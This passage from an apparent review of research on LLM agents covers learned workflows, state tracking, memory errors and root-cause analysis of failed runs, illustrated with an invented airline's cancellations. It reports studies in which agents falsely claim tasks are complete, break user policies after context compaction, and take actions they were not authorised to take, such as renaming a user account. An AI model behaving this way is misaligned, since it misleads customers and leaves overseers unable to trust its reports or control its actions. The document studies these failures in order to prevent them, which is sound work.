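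When each workflow came from a single run, writing it in three passes rather than one raised error-free success from 65.9% to 86.3%. Overall success was 84.6% with one pass and 87.5% with three, about the same as with no memory. Pooling several runs of a task into one workflow added about 6 points. Most of the improvement in overall success thus seems to come from comparing runs, which fits the idea behind the pairing step.

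Randomly chosen workflows also helped, raising success from 87.0% with no memory to 91.5%. Workflows chosen by similarity gave 94.6%, so only part of their gain came from having the right procedure for the task. Perhaps many ToolSandbox tasks share the same tools and settings, so that almost any workflow contains something useful.

### Testing on the tasks that taught the workflow

A serious weakness of all these results is that Zhou and colleagues collected experience on the same benchmark tasks they later used for testing. In most of the ToolSandbox comparisons, they even gave the agent the workflow for the exact task it was attempting. In real use, an airline gets many similar requests but not the same customer with the same reservation twice.

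An appendix reports a test of transfer that excludes a task's own workflow from the library. Performance on ToolSandbox drops clearly but stays above that of several other methods, including Reflexion and AutoGuide. This is encouraging, but the library may still contain a workflow from a closely related task. The text-message workflow above comes from a task whose name ends in "latest_alt", which suggests that the task has another version.

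Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, built a benchmark of 382 workplace tasks from six professional roles to test transfer directly. Each task uses one or more of 22 skills, which are short reusable documents that tell the agent how to do a kind of work, much like plain-text workflows. Five systems revised skills for PDF files, spreadsheets and presentations after seeing an agent's runs, and the team then measured the average share of automated tests passed.

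Gains on the training tasks did not reliably predict gains on held-out tasks. When the systems learned from narrow experience, EvoSkill gained 14.9 points on the training tasks but lost 2.7 on the held-out ones, while MemP gained 13.9 and 2.5 points respectively. With more varied experience, another system, Hermes, gained only 3.7 points on the training tasks but 18.0 on the held-out ones, and EvoSkill's scores fell on both. The exact sizes deserve little weight because the 382 tasks are spread over 22 skills, which leaves only about four held-out tasks per skill on average. Still, the two kinds of gain showed no steady relationship, which is a good reason to discount results from familiar tasks.

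### Procedures that become too specialised

In another experiment, Belikova and colleagues refined the PDF skill on tasks from one profession and tested it on tasks from another. Scores rose by 11.7 points for project managers and 6.2 for data scientists with the version refined for their own role. Swapping the versions lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers mostly need PDFs summarised for executives, while data scientists need the contents extracted as data, so advice that suits one group hinders the other.

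Airlines have similar divisions. A cancellation workflow learned from business travellers, who often buy flexible tickets, could work for months and then fail when the airline starts using the agent for holiday bookings. The tools and the wording of the request would be the same, so the retrieval system would probably score the workflow as an excellent match.

Even general-purpose guidance can hurt. On infrastructure tasks, GPT-5.4 Mini fully solved 60.0% with no skill and 48.7% with the better of two versions of the relevant skills. Averaged over roles and models, the benefit was 2.8 points, but this figure also uses whichever version did better, so it somewhat overstates the benefit to someone who must choose a version in advance.

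### When a mismatch does no harm

A procedure that doesn't fit the task won't always cause an error. In *Procedural Memory Under Change*, Cao (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a stored shopping procedure that told it to find the cheapest item in each category and add up the prices. The new tasks broke the procedure's assumptions by changing the quantities, presenting the products in a different format or discounting a particular pair of items.

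In one task, the cheapest almonds and the cheapest rice crackers cost $4 each, for a total of $8. Another pair cost $6 each but came with a $5 discount, for a total of $7. An agent that followed the stored procedure would pay $8. The model chose the $7 pair whether it was given the original procedure, a paraphrase of it, an adapted version or no procedure.

None of the errors Cao predicted appeared in the 32 runs of the main experiment. Only about half of those runs combined a stored procedure with a task it didn't fit; the rest had no procedure or served as controls. If we treat the roughly 16 relevant runs as independent, zero errors would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to 17%. Cao ran each combination once, with one model and a few invented tasks, and makes no claim about how common such errors are.

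Earlier runs had looked more worrying. On one task, the model spent $36.80 instead of $20.00 with each of two stored procedures, but found the right answer without one. Across 27 early runs, all three errors occurred in the 18 runs with a stored procedure. This isn't strong evidence that stored procedures cause errors, because three errors scattered at random would all fall in those 18 runs about 28% of the time. Follow-up tests found no recurring pattern, and the cause of the original error remains unknown.

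The more important limit is that Cao's prompts contained everything the model needed, including the discount, so it could correct the procedure. Dana's agent may have to make a read call to learn the fare rules, and the workflow omits that call. Cao suggests making the current evidence harder to reach in future tests, which would bring the experiment much closer to Dana's case.

### How the same experience can help or hurt

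Jiang and colleagues gave agents guidance drawn from the same source runs in two different forms. The first, which they call workflow memory, was a cleaned-up record of the original actions. The second was a skill document listing when to use the procedure, its preconditions, its steps, known pitfalls and a final check. They compared both forms against giving no guidance, using 528 matched sets of command-line runs.

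| Comparison | Difference in success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned-up record against no guidance | −3.2 points | −8.1 to +2.1 |
| Skill against no guidance | +2.8 points | −2.3 to +8.0 |
| Skill against cleaned-up record | +6.1 points | +0.8 to +11.4 |

Only the last interval excludes zero. The form of the experience clearly matters, but in this comparison it is uncertain whether having experience is better than having none. The agents also worked on the same tasks that had produced the guidance, which should have made a benefit easier to find.

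A language model compared the runs and labelled what had gone wrong. Agents with the cleaned-up records ran out of time in 10.6% of runs, compared with 1.7% for agents without guidance, apparently because the records kept long detours and failed attempts. Agents with skills misapplied or ignored the advice in 10.0% of runs, for example by following a step when its conditions no longer held. However, failures to set up the software environment fell from 5.3% to 0.2%. A learned procedure seems best at preventing repeated practical mistakes, and weaker where the agent has to judge whether the procedure applies.

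Success also depended on the mix of source runs. In all six combinations of agent and benchmark, skills from five successful runs beat the no-guidance baseline and skills from five failed runs fell below it. The best skills came from sets that included one or two failed runs in two combinations and from only successful runs in the other four, so the failed runs that WISE-Flow relies on for contrast don't always help.

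As the library grew from 5 skills to 100, the share of consulted skills that were the right ones fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but task success rose slightly, from 36.4% to 39.3%. Agents often found useful advice in related skills or managed without any. A coding agent can test its work and try again, but an agent that cancels a booking using the steps for a different fare may not get a second attempt.

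### Testing a workflow by running it

Zhou and colleagues suggest executable verification as a remedy for faulty induction. *FLOWSCOUT* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts a version of this into practice. Its program finds the most common pattern of tool calls in past records, turns it into a draft workflow and compiles the draft into a Python script. It then runs the script on past requests and compares the results with the records. A search procedure adds, removes or rewires steps and tests each new version the same way. The program sets aside some of the records to choose the final workflow.

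One of its two scores measures the tool calls:

TC = length of the longest matching sequence of calls / the larger of the two numbers of calls

A call matches if it uses the same tool with the same arguments as the recorded call. The other score is a language model's rating of the final answer. The search looks for the workflow with the highest sum of the two average scores.

On finance, sports, travel and weather tasks, Hao and colleagues report that TC improved by at least 93% and the answer score by at least 18% (presumably in relative terms) over three alternatives. Results also varied less between repeated runs, but the workflows cost at least 24% more to run than the two agent-based alternatives. The gain in TC is less impressive than it looks, because TC is one of the two quantities the search tries to maximise.

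Running a workflow can expose a broken step or a wrong argument that someone reading it might miss. Whether it exposes a missing condition depends on the records. Suppose 99 of the airline's 100 past requests concern flexible tickets and one concerns a Saver ticket. The staff checked the fare rules only for the Saver ticket because they knew the others were refundable.

- A workflow that never checks the fare matches the records perfectly for the 99 flexible tickets. Even if its answer for the Saver ticket scores 0, its two averages add up to about 1.985 out of 2.
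- A workflow that always checks the fare gives the right answer every time. But it makes five calls where the staff made four, so TC is 0.8 for each flexible ticket and the total is only about 1.80.

Of the two workflows, the search would select the one that wrongly cancels Dana's ticket. The search can also create a third version that checks only Saver tickets. This version would score a perfect 2, but that is only 0.015 more than the dangerous version. The gap is so small because the score is averaged over past requests and penalises extra read calls as heavily as wrong write calls. A developer could fix much of this by giving forbidden write calls a score of zero, as ToolSandbox does with minefields, and by adding test requests that the agent should refuse.

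Replaying write calls also requires a sandbox, because running old cancellation requests against a live service would cancel real bookings. Any difference between the sandbox and the live service can then affect the test results.

### When to trust a learned workflow

A learned workflow is most likely to help when the task recurs, its mistakes produce clear error messages, and someone has labelled the source runs correctly. The worst outcome is then often a wasted step. The risk is greatest when the workflow omits a condition that happened to hold in every past run, the tools don't enforce that condition, and the next write call is hard to reverse. A high success rate on past requests doesn't reveal this risk, because the omission made no difference to them.

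In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting memory, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent may replay a procedure from one successful run in a situation it no longer fits. They propose recording where each stored item came from and where it may apply. In the airline example, labelling the procedure "learned from refundable tickets only" would help Dana more than another hundred successful cancellations of such tickets, as long as the agent had to compare the label with her fare before cancelling.

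The most informative experiment for her case would take little work. A team could induce one workflow from refundable tickets alone and another from a mixture that includes correctly refused requests, then test both on Saver tickets alongside an agent with no workflow. If the first workflow led to more wrongful cancellations than having none, the workflow itself would be causing harm beyond the agent's usual mistakes.

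## Experiments on losing track of where a task stands

A correct workflow only helps if the agent correctly tracks which step it has reached. If the agent mistakenly treats a customer as having agreed to a cancellation, the next step in the workflow is the cancel call. Checking the workflow afterwards will not reveal the error, because the workflow itself is correct.

### How WISE-Flow estimates the current step

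Zhou and colleagues use a simple rule for progress localisation. For each workflow it retrieves, their program:

1. takes the last tool call that succeeded;
2. finds the planned step most similar to that call;
3. proposes the step that comes next in the list;
4. asks a language model whether the record so far meets that step's prerequisites.

A single call is therefore the only evidence of position. The planned steps are action names, such as "cancel reservation", without reservation numbers. A customer's yes doesn't change the position because it isn't a tool call, so only the prerequisite check can take it into account.

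Suppose another customer of the invented airline, Omar, has two flexible tickets, one to Rome and one to Oslo. He asks the agent to cancel the Rome ticket and tell him how much cancelling the Oslo ticket would cost. The workflow lists five tool calls (identify, read, check fare, cancel, refund) and correctly requires the customer's agreement before cancelling.

| Latest event | Step the rule proposes | What the task needs |
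|---|---|---|
| The agent checks the Rome fare: full refund | cancel | Omar's yes for Rome |
| Omar says yes | cancel | cancel Rome |
| The agent cancels Rome | refund | refund Rome |
| The agent refunds Rome | none, the list has ended | read the Oslo booking |
| The agent reads the Oslo booking | check fare | check the Oslo fare |
| The agent checks the Oslo fare: €90 fee | cancel | tell Omar about the fee |

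After the last event, the language model checks the prerequisites for cancelling. The agent has identified Omar and read the booking, and the fare allows cancellation for a fee. The record also contains a clear yes from Omar, but he gave it for Rome. If the model counts that yes towards the cancellation, every prerequisite appears to be met, and the agent cancels a flight that Omar had only asked about.

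A careful model would notice the mistake. Replacing "the customer has agreed" with "the customer has agreed to the terms for this reservation" would also help, because it ties the agreement to one booking.

### Branches, repeated actions and interleaved tasks

Zhou and colleagues concede that their rule can misjudge the stage in three situations, all of which are common at an airline.

Workflows often branch. After the fare check, a flexible ticket leads to a cancellation, while a Saver ticket leads to an offer to change the date. A list has only one step after the fare check, so the rule gives the wrong suggestion for one of the two tickets.

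The same action can also appear twice in a workflow. An airline may want its agent to read the reservation before cancelling and again afterwards, to confirm that the cancellation went through. A read call matches both steps, so the next step could be the fare check or the refund.

The rule can fail when tasks are interleaved because it keeps one position for the whole conversation. If the agent reads the Oslo booking after cancelling Rome but before refunding it, the position returns to step 2 and the suggestions no longer include the Rome refund.

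Zhou and colleagues suggest three alternatives, one of which is to match a longer sequence of calls. This would identify the repeated read, because a read that follows a cancel call must be the confirming one. It wouldn't distinguish Rome from Oslo unless the program also sorted the calls by reservation number.

Another approach is to check the airline's database, which shows whether the Rome reservation was cancelled and refunded, regardless of the order of the calls. The database probably doesn't show what Omar agreed to, so the airline would have to record each agreement with its reservation and price. A program could then enforce those agreements.

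A program could also keep a probability for each stage and update it after every event:

new P(stage) ∝ P(event | stage) × P(stage)

Suppose the program gives a 60% chance that the agent is at a stage before the cancellation and a 40% chance that it is at a later one. The agent then makes a read call, which happens 90% of the time at the earlier stage and 30% of the time at the later one. Multiplying gives 0.54 and 0.12, so the chance of the earlier stage rises to 0.54/0.66, or about 82%. That is enough certainty to choose another read call, but not to cancel a flight.

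These are proposals, and the ablations of WISE-Flow don't test the alignment rule separately. How often it picks the wrong step is unknown.

### Tracking in artificial tasks

In Serval's 400-step experiment, the small model Qwen3-8B had to count the records, copy a code in capitals from each one and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead of the code and sum. At every step, Serval separately scored the count, whether the model recognized duplicates, and the local processing (code and sum).

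Missing a duplicate is like an airline agent refunding a customer twice, while a false alarm is like the agent skipping a refund because it seems to have gone out already. False alarms rose from 1 of 3,860 new records in the first half of the runs to 39 of 3,740 in the second half.

The counter had been error-free until Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record. It then failed in all 20 runs, and on one machine 63% of all lines had the wrong count. Errors in the code and sum stayed below 1%. Adding a list of the codes seen so far reduced duplicate errors, as intended, but also made the counter fail in all 20 runs. WISE-Flow also adds text to the agent's context, so it might disrupt tracking while supplying a useful procedure. One small model counting records is weak evidence for that, but it would be easy to test.

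Serval then tried to protect the counter in 200-step runs that contained the same irrelevant text. The counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without help and in none when an exact statement of the last count preceded each record. Neutral text of the same length didn't help, and the counter failed in 19 runs.

A single reminder after the first error was much less dependable. Of the 15 runs that needed one, eight recovered for at least five steps, and four of those later relapsed. The reminders came from a program with access to the true count. An airline's database could similarly supply the status of a booking, but a program could include Omar's consent in a reminder only if someone had recorded it.

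*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested state tracking with actual tool calls. The model, gpt-oss-120b, had to compute an MD5 hash, a 32-character string computed from a text, in 196 calls: two to set up, three in each of 64 rounds and two to finish. It had to carry four numbers of up to ten digits from round to round. The tools did the arithmetic exactly, so wrong results came from the model's tracking errors.

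With one hosting provider, 34 of 105 sessions produced a hash, and 21 of those (62%) were correct. In the pⁿ model, a 62% success rate over 196 calls means about 99.75% accuracy per call. This excludes the 71 sessions that never produced a hash, nearly half of which halted within the first 24 calls. Counting every session gives a success rate of 20%, which is too low because some of the 71 were development runs that the researchers aborted. With another provider, only two sessions produced a hash, and both were wrong.

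The most common original error was putting the four numbers back in the wrong order. The model also dropped calls, repeated them and finished early. In seven long runs, all unsuccessful, it jumped from round 39 to round 48. The eight skipped rounds account for 24 calls, which is the difference between a full run of 196 calls and one that Pai and Xian describe as finishing after 172. The tools accepted the calls after the jump as usual.

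Success also depended on the software around the model. The model failed when Pai and Xian removed its earlier reasoning from its context. It also failed, usually within 12 to 24 calls, when they moved the same words into its ordinary messages. A developer who changes hosting provider should therefore test the agent again, even if the model is the same.

Some agents fail to detect that they have finished a task. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that navigate an environment and handle objects. InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around. Gemini-3.1-Pro had only four such episodes. This failure is a bigger problem when the agent can repeat an action such as issuing a refund.

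### Errors stored in memory

Some agents keep a written memory that the model updates after each turn, so a mistake can outlast the message that contained it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, traced how this happens in 144 simulated conversations of 15 turns. At turn 3, they replaced the assistant's answer with either a correct one or a nearly identical one with one false statement.

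The false statement could affect later turns through the memory or through the user's next question, which might be based on the error. Xiao and colleagues ran four versions of each conversation, with the error entering through the memory, the question, both or neither. They measured the effect of each pathway by comparing the other versions with the error-free one.

With Qwen2.5-7B and both pathways open, the error raised the share of replies containing the false statement by 58 percentage points one turn later, but by only 4 points after 12 turns. A direct question about the fact revealed longer-lasting effects, and the memory pathway contributed more to them than the question pathway. An agent can therefore stop repeating a mistake that is still in its memory.

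How long errors lasted also depended on the type of memory. They gradually faded from a memory that the model kept rewriting but stayed in one that stored each exchange as a separate entry.

In a separate test with the rewritten memory, Xiao and colleagues made a one-time repair three turns after the error and measured what remained:

| What they restored | Remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
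| Nothing | 0.178 | none |
| The conversation only | 0.129 | 27.5% |
| The memory only | 0.053 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

If an agent wrongly tells Omar that cancelling Oslo is free, correcting the message may leave the false price in the agent's notes. These repairs were easier than real ones because the researchers knew which statement was false and had a clean copy to restore. They kept only the 125 of 144 conversations in which Qwen's memory contained the error after the wrong answer but not after the correct one, so the results don't show how often a mistake gets stored. The models were small and made no tool calls.

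### Acting too early and stopping too early in service tasks

Evidence from service tasks is closer to Omar's case but harder to interpret. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 656 simulated cases from areas such as customer operations, finance and healthcare. They tested each model in two harnesses.

For each action, a program tracked which facts the agent had already established and which customer, charge or other item each fact was about. Reading that one charge was $49.99 doesn't establish the amount of another charge, even if the two are equal. Similarly, Omar's agreement to cancel his Rome booking doesn't establish that he agreed to cancel the Oslo one.

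| Problem | Range across the ten combinations |
|---|---|
| Stopped before finishing the required checks, in tasks where the agent should take no action | 22% to 63% of runs |
| Acted before finishing the checks, in single-action tasks | 37% to 67% of runs with an attempted action |
| Took at least one action but failed the workflow, with steps in a fixed order | 12% to 33% of runs |
| Took at least one action but failed the workflow, with a partly flexible order | 10% to 29% of runs |

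When agents did finish the checks before acting, they got the single action right in at least 93% of runs for nine of the ten combinations, and in 83% for the tenth.

Lin and colleagues also gave three combinations the same 100 cases in two forms. In one form, the agents saw all the evidence and a proposed action, and they correctly judged the action to be allowed in 95% to 99% of cases. In the other, they had to gather the evidence and act themselves, and they succeeded in only 28% to 52% of cases. The gap was much smaller in another test that supplied the proposed action in both forms, so part of the difficulty is working out which action to take.

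These figures don't measure lost position alone. An agent that acts too early may have miscounted its steps or never planned to make the check, and the logs look the same in both cases. Some agents also acted without an answer. When the researchers made one decisive record unavailable, three combinations still acted in 47% to 54% of runs. The agent called the affected tool in 65 of the 66 runs with an action, though not necessarily before acting.

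### False claims of completion

Premature stopping does more harm when the agent tells the customer that everything is done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 runs on τ²-bench by models from eight families. The agent falsely claimed success in 44% to 52% of failed runs in the airline and retail domains, compared with 3% in telecom.

The paper's explanation is that the simulated telecom customer can check whether the phone works. An airline customer may not discover a missing refund for weeks. This explanation is plausible, but telecom tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. A faulty answer key would also make a true claim of success look false. Written reasoning didn't prevent the problem. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate, 79%, and in its reasoning it tended to justify the claim of success without checking it.

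The percentages are shares of failed tasks. If an agent fails 30% of airline tasks and makes a false claim in half of those failures, about 15% of all customers get a false confirmation.

On computer-use tasks, such as editing spreadsheets, *CURA* (2026) found that 267 of 331 completion claims were correct. In 64 of the 71 failures, the agent wrongly claimed to have completed the task. Claims were also less reliable on longer runs, when a supervisor would most want to rely on them.

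Only six of those failures used all the available steps, and four of the six were loops. In three, the agent kept reopening the same spreadsheet tool about every 15 steps. A simple rule for spotting repeated actions agreed with human reviewers on 12 of 15 long runs, but it also flagged legitimate work such as formatting table cells one by one. Repetition alone doesn't show that an agent is lost, so a loop detector also needs some measure of progress.

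An agent can check the result of its work and still ignore what it finds. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) analysed 21 false completion reports from a task in which a change had to take effect at a target within 30 seconds. Only one report was made without any check. In six cases, the agent looked at the target, found nothing there and reported success anyway. In another five, the change took effect, but too late.

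*VAmoS Bench* (2026) describes similar cases in simulated phone calls. Of 27 unsupported statements by voice agents, 14 had no basis in any tool result, 4 contradicted a tool result, and 9 were premature or misstated the existing situation.

An agent can also do the work correctly but put it in the wrong place. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to a different branch from the one the requested update used, and reported that it was done.

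### Instructions lost in a summary

When a conversation grows too long for the model's context, many harnesses replace the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary omits a condition, the agent may continue as though nobody had set it.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested an agent that reviewed an inbox and suggested deletions. The user told it, "don't act until I tell you to." After compaction at 100,000 tokens, the user sent a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete anything. The agent deleted emails anyway in 30% of sessions. Restating the instruction in that message reduced the figure to 13%, so forgetting wasn't the only problem.

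*Governance Decay* (2026) gives stronger evidence that the missing text causes violations. No model broke the stated policy while it was fully visible, but after one compaction the average violation rate was 30%. One model, GLM, broke the policy in 60% of runs when the researchers removed it from a summary, and in none when they put it back into the same summary. The violation rate depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. Every agent tested had a violation rate of 7% to 13% with summaries by GLM, while summaries by DeepSeek or Claude led to rates of 33% to 93%.

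Summaries lose some kinds of instructions more often than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions and found that about 81% survived compaction. Summaries lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A coding agent can recover many of the instructions about what to build from its own files, which show what it has built so far. Omar's request to price the Oslo cancellation without going ahead is an instruction to leave something alone, and the airline's booking record would not show that he had made it.

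## What failed runs show when they are read step by step

Experimenters who plant an error know where it began. When an agent fails without a planted error, someone has to read the trajectory to find where the failure began, which is called root-cause annotation. These runs contain mistakes that no experimenter thought to plant. But the annotator already knows how each run ended, so an early oddity can easily look like the cause.

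### Where a failure begins

Researchers don't agree on what counts as the origin. Suppose Dana's run had an extra slip at the start:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens another customer's reservation, sees the wrong name and opens Dana's |
| 2 | It assumes that her ticket is refundable without checking the fare |
| 3 | It offers a full refund, and she agrees |
| 4 | It cancels the flight |
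| 5 | It refunds €240 |
| 6 | An auditor finds that the refund broke the fare rules |

Wang and colleagues look for the earliest fault whose consequences reach the failure, which here is step 2.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the origin of a failure as the earliest decisive mistake. To test whether a mistake is decisive, the annotator imagines replacing it with a correct action, keeping the earlier steps and adjusting the later ones so that they are correct too. If the run would then succeed, the mistake is decisive. Read literally, this definition makes step 1 the origin, even though the agent had already repaired that slip, because a run with no mistakes from step 1 onwards succeeds. In practice the annotators looked for the most serious mistakes, so they would probably choose step 2 as well.

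*Aegis* (2025), an analysis of 142 failed runs, locates each failure at the first unsuccessful subtask and ignores slips that the agent corrects. The location therefore depends on how the task is divided into subtasks.

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) mark three points instead of one: the error that decides the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovers, and the first visible sign of trouble. In Dana's run these are steps 2, 4 and 6. Saying that failures "begin early" therefore means something slightly different in each study.

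### Two collections of failed runs

Much of this research uses Who&When, a collection that Zhang and colleagues built from 184 logs of failed runs. The logs come from 127 systems of cooperating language-model agents. Magentic-One, a hand-built team whose orchestrator directs agents for browsing, files, code and a terminal, produced 58 of them. The other 126 come from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled for individual questions. Most of the tasks are research questions from the benchmarks GAIA and AssistantBench. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs. Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they settled the doubtful ones by discussion.

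The other collection, MAD, accompanies MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure in multi-agent systems. The human-labelled part of MAD has 19 runs from systems such as MetaGPT and ChatDev, whose agents write software together. MAST labels describe symptoms, which can have very different origins, so a developer who knew only the label wouldn't know what to fix. Wang and colleagues applied the label "incorrect verification" to 44 failed runs and traced 16 to wrong decisions, 16 to invented facts, 6 to garbled handoffs between agents, 4 to misread results and 2 to faulty task descriptions.

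### Ninety-five failures, traced back

Wang and colleagues annotated 95 failed runs, 88 from Who&When and 7 from MAD. Their protocol has 38 fields, which record where the fault entered, which later steps reused the wrong state, whether anything in the trajectory contradicted it, and how the agents responded. Each entry for a step must cite a specific place in the log. Claude, a language model, did the annotation, with a separate instance reading each run in full.

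| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median position of the origin (Who&When runs) | 0.18 of the way through |
| Median gap between origin and symptom (Who&When runs) | 0.67 of the run, or 5.5 steps |
| Evidence against the error appeared before the failure | 68 of 95 runs (72%) |
| No agent acted on that evidence | 60 of those 68 runs (88%) |
| An agent or tool flagged a problem | 29 runs (31%) |
| A response fully removed the wrong state | no runs |
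| Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough | 35 runs |

In a 30-step run, an origin at 0.18 is around step 5. The long gap between origin and symptom adds less information than it seems to, because Wang and colleagues define the symptom as the point where the system gives its failing answer or the run stops. That point is normally near the end, so an early origin almost guarantees a long gap. Choosing the earliest fault that leads to the failure as the origin also favours early origins.

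The finding on unused evidence is more informative. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input, but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms it was checking as verified. The airline equivalent would be an agent that reads a booking marked "Saver" and then offers a refund.

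About a quarter of the faults were fabrications. Some agents made well-formed tool calls that contained a placeholder, such as the words "your Google Maps API key" where the key should have gone, and the tool reported success.

I put little weight on the finding that no response removed the wrong state, because the sample includes only failures. If an agent had noticed its error and fully repaired it, the run would usually have succeeded and been left out of the study. Including only failures also inflates the share of runs with unused evidence.

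The count of 35 runs that a restore would have saved is also a judgment from reading, since nobody re-ran them. In 56 others, Wang and colleagues judged that the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a rollback would have restarted the agent with the same fault.

Two larger limits are that a single language model did the annotation and that no human checked a sample of it. In a rough comparison with the human labels in Who&When, Claude chose the same step as the human label in 40 of 88 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. In most of those 11, the human label marked a real error that the agents later repaired, which matches the literal counterfactual definition.

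The tasks are also a poor match for customer service. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system. The study is evidence about how wrong beliefs start and persist, but it can't show how they lead to harmful write calls.

### The renamed account as a worked example

Wang and colleagues illustrate their method with the agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and then waited for a reply from the real Alex. This run comes from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, and isn't one of the 95.

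| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Origin | The agent decides to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory |
| Rule broken | The task gave it no authority to change user accounts |
| Propagation | It messages the wrong colleague and then believes that it has asked Alex |
| Contradicting evidence | Two results displayed it |
| Detection and response | None |
| Consequence | 81 turns of waiting, with no repository copied |
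| Would restoring the agent's state be enough? | No, the account would keep its new name |

The label for such a run would usually be something like "the agent got stuck", which describes the waiting. By reading the record, a developer can find the permission that let the agent edit accounts and the evidence the agent ignored.

The log shows the order of the two mistakes, but not whether the renaming caused the failure. If the agent had kept its original name, it could still have written to the wrong colleague and waited just as long.

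### What successful runs add

Failed runs alone can't show which habits lead to failure, because successful runs may share them. Zhao and colleagues therefore studied 610 successful runs alongside 1,184 failed ones, all on the same 89 command-line tasks. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each in three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for the failures, and two people reviewed each run and decided the final labels.

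Failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, the agent was past recovery at about step 12, and the first visible sign appeared at about step 16. Within each run, the median window for recovery after the decisive error was one step, and 39% of decisive errors left none. The gap between steps 7 and 12 overstates this window because the medians were calculated separately.

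In one run, an agent tried to enter a code repository at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong directory. None of these steps produced an error message, and the agent discovered the mistake only at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository.

Zhao and colleagues attribute 58% of the decisive errors to misuse of information already available, and 33% to a lack of knowledge or skill. The most common single cause, at 31%, was acting on an unverified assumption. These findings are consistent with the unused evidence in the 95 runs, and people finalised the labels in their study.

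Mistakes were also common in successful runs, 71% of which recovered from at least one error. Successful and failed runs received visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%). But 92% of the successful runs responded to a signal, compared with 37% of the failed runs before they passed the point of no return.

That contrast probably overstates the effect of paying attention. A successful run never passes a point of no return, so its agent has the whole run to respond, while agents in the failed runs had a median of about 12 steps. The easier tasks may also produce errors that are easier to fix. Still, the gap is large, and signals appeared at a similar rate in both groups, so the failing agents probably had some warning.

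### Do mistakes in write calls matter more?

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, asked this about τ-bench. For every run, they counted the write calls and the read calls and took the difference from a successful reference run. They then fitted a logistic regression:

ln(odds of success) = a + b × (difference in write calls) + c × (difference in read calls)

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Each unit of difference multiplies these odds by an odds ratio, which is eᵇ for write calls and eᶜ for read calls.

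| Model | Retail, write | Retail, read | Airline, write | Airline, read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.81 |

For an airline task that GPT-5 would solve 70% of the time, the statistical model predicts that one extra or missing write call lowers the success rate to 23%, while one extra or missing read call lowers it only to 69%.

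These numbers are not decisive, because much of the gap comes from how τ-bench scores runs. It compares final databases, so an extra cancellation usually fails the run by definition, while an extra read call makes no difference. The answer keys also contained mistakes, which Cuadron and colleagues corrected in a revised set of tasks.

The regression also hides how read errors cause harm. Dana's agent skips one read call and therefore makes two write calls it shouldn't. The regression estimates the effect of read calls while holding the number of write calls fixed, so it attributes almost none of the failure to the skipped fare check. Counting calls also misses wrong arguments. If Omar's agent cancels Oslo instead of Rome, it still makes the expected number of write calls, so the difference between the actual and expected counts is zero.

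The analysis supports putting checks at write calls. These made up only 14% to 18% of steps, and an agent with a wrong belief about a booking has to make one before it can change the booking, even if the mistake began much earlier. The analysis doesn't show that read errors are harmless or that failures start at write calls.

### Can a program find the origin?

Reading logs by hand is slow, so several teams have tried to automate it. Zhang and colleagues gave language models the Who&When logs in one of three ways: whole, one step at a time, or in halves, with the model repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. The highest accuracies were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. They tested models including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, and newer ones may well do better.

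The labels are part of the problem. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs and found that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs ended when a content filter at the model's provider blocked the orchestrator. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25. An agent may have made a real mistake earlier in those runs, but a method can score well on them without explaining why the final answer was wrong.

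Wang (2026), in *AGENTTRACE*, reports a far higher success rate, 94.9%. The AgentTrace program graphs which steps of a run fed into which, traces back from the visible error and ranks the possible causes. The test used 550 artificial runs of 8 to 15 steps, each with one planted bug. Artificial runs have the advantage that the cause is known and removing the bug prevents the error.

A 2023 version of GPT-4 found the right step in 68.5% of the same runs. Its instructions named the step where the system failed and asked for the earliest cause. In 82 of its 173 wrong answers, it returned the failing step. In one example, a coder wrote a faulty comparison at step 3, a reviewer approved it, and the program crashed at step 5, which GPT-4 chose as the earliest cause.

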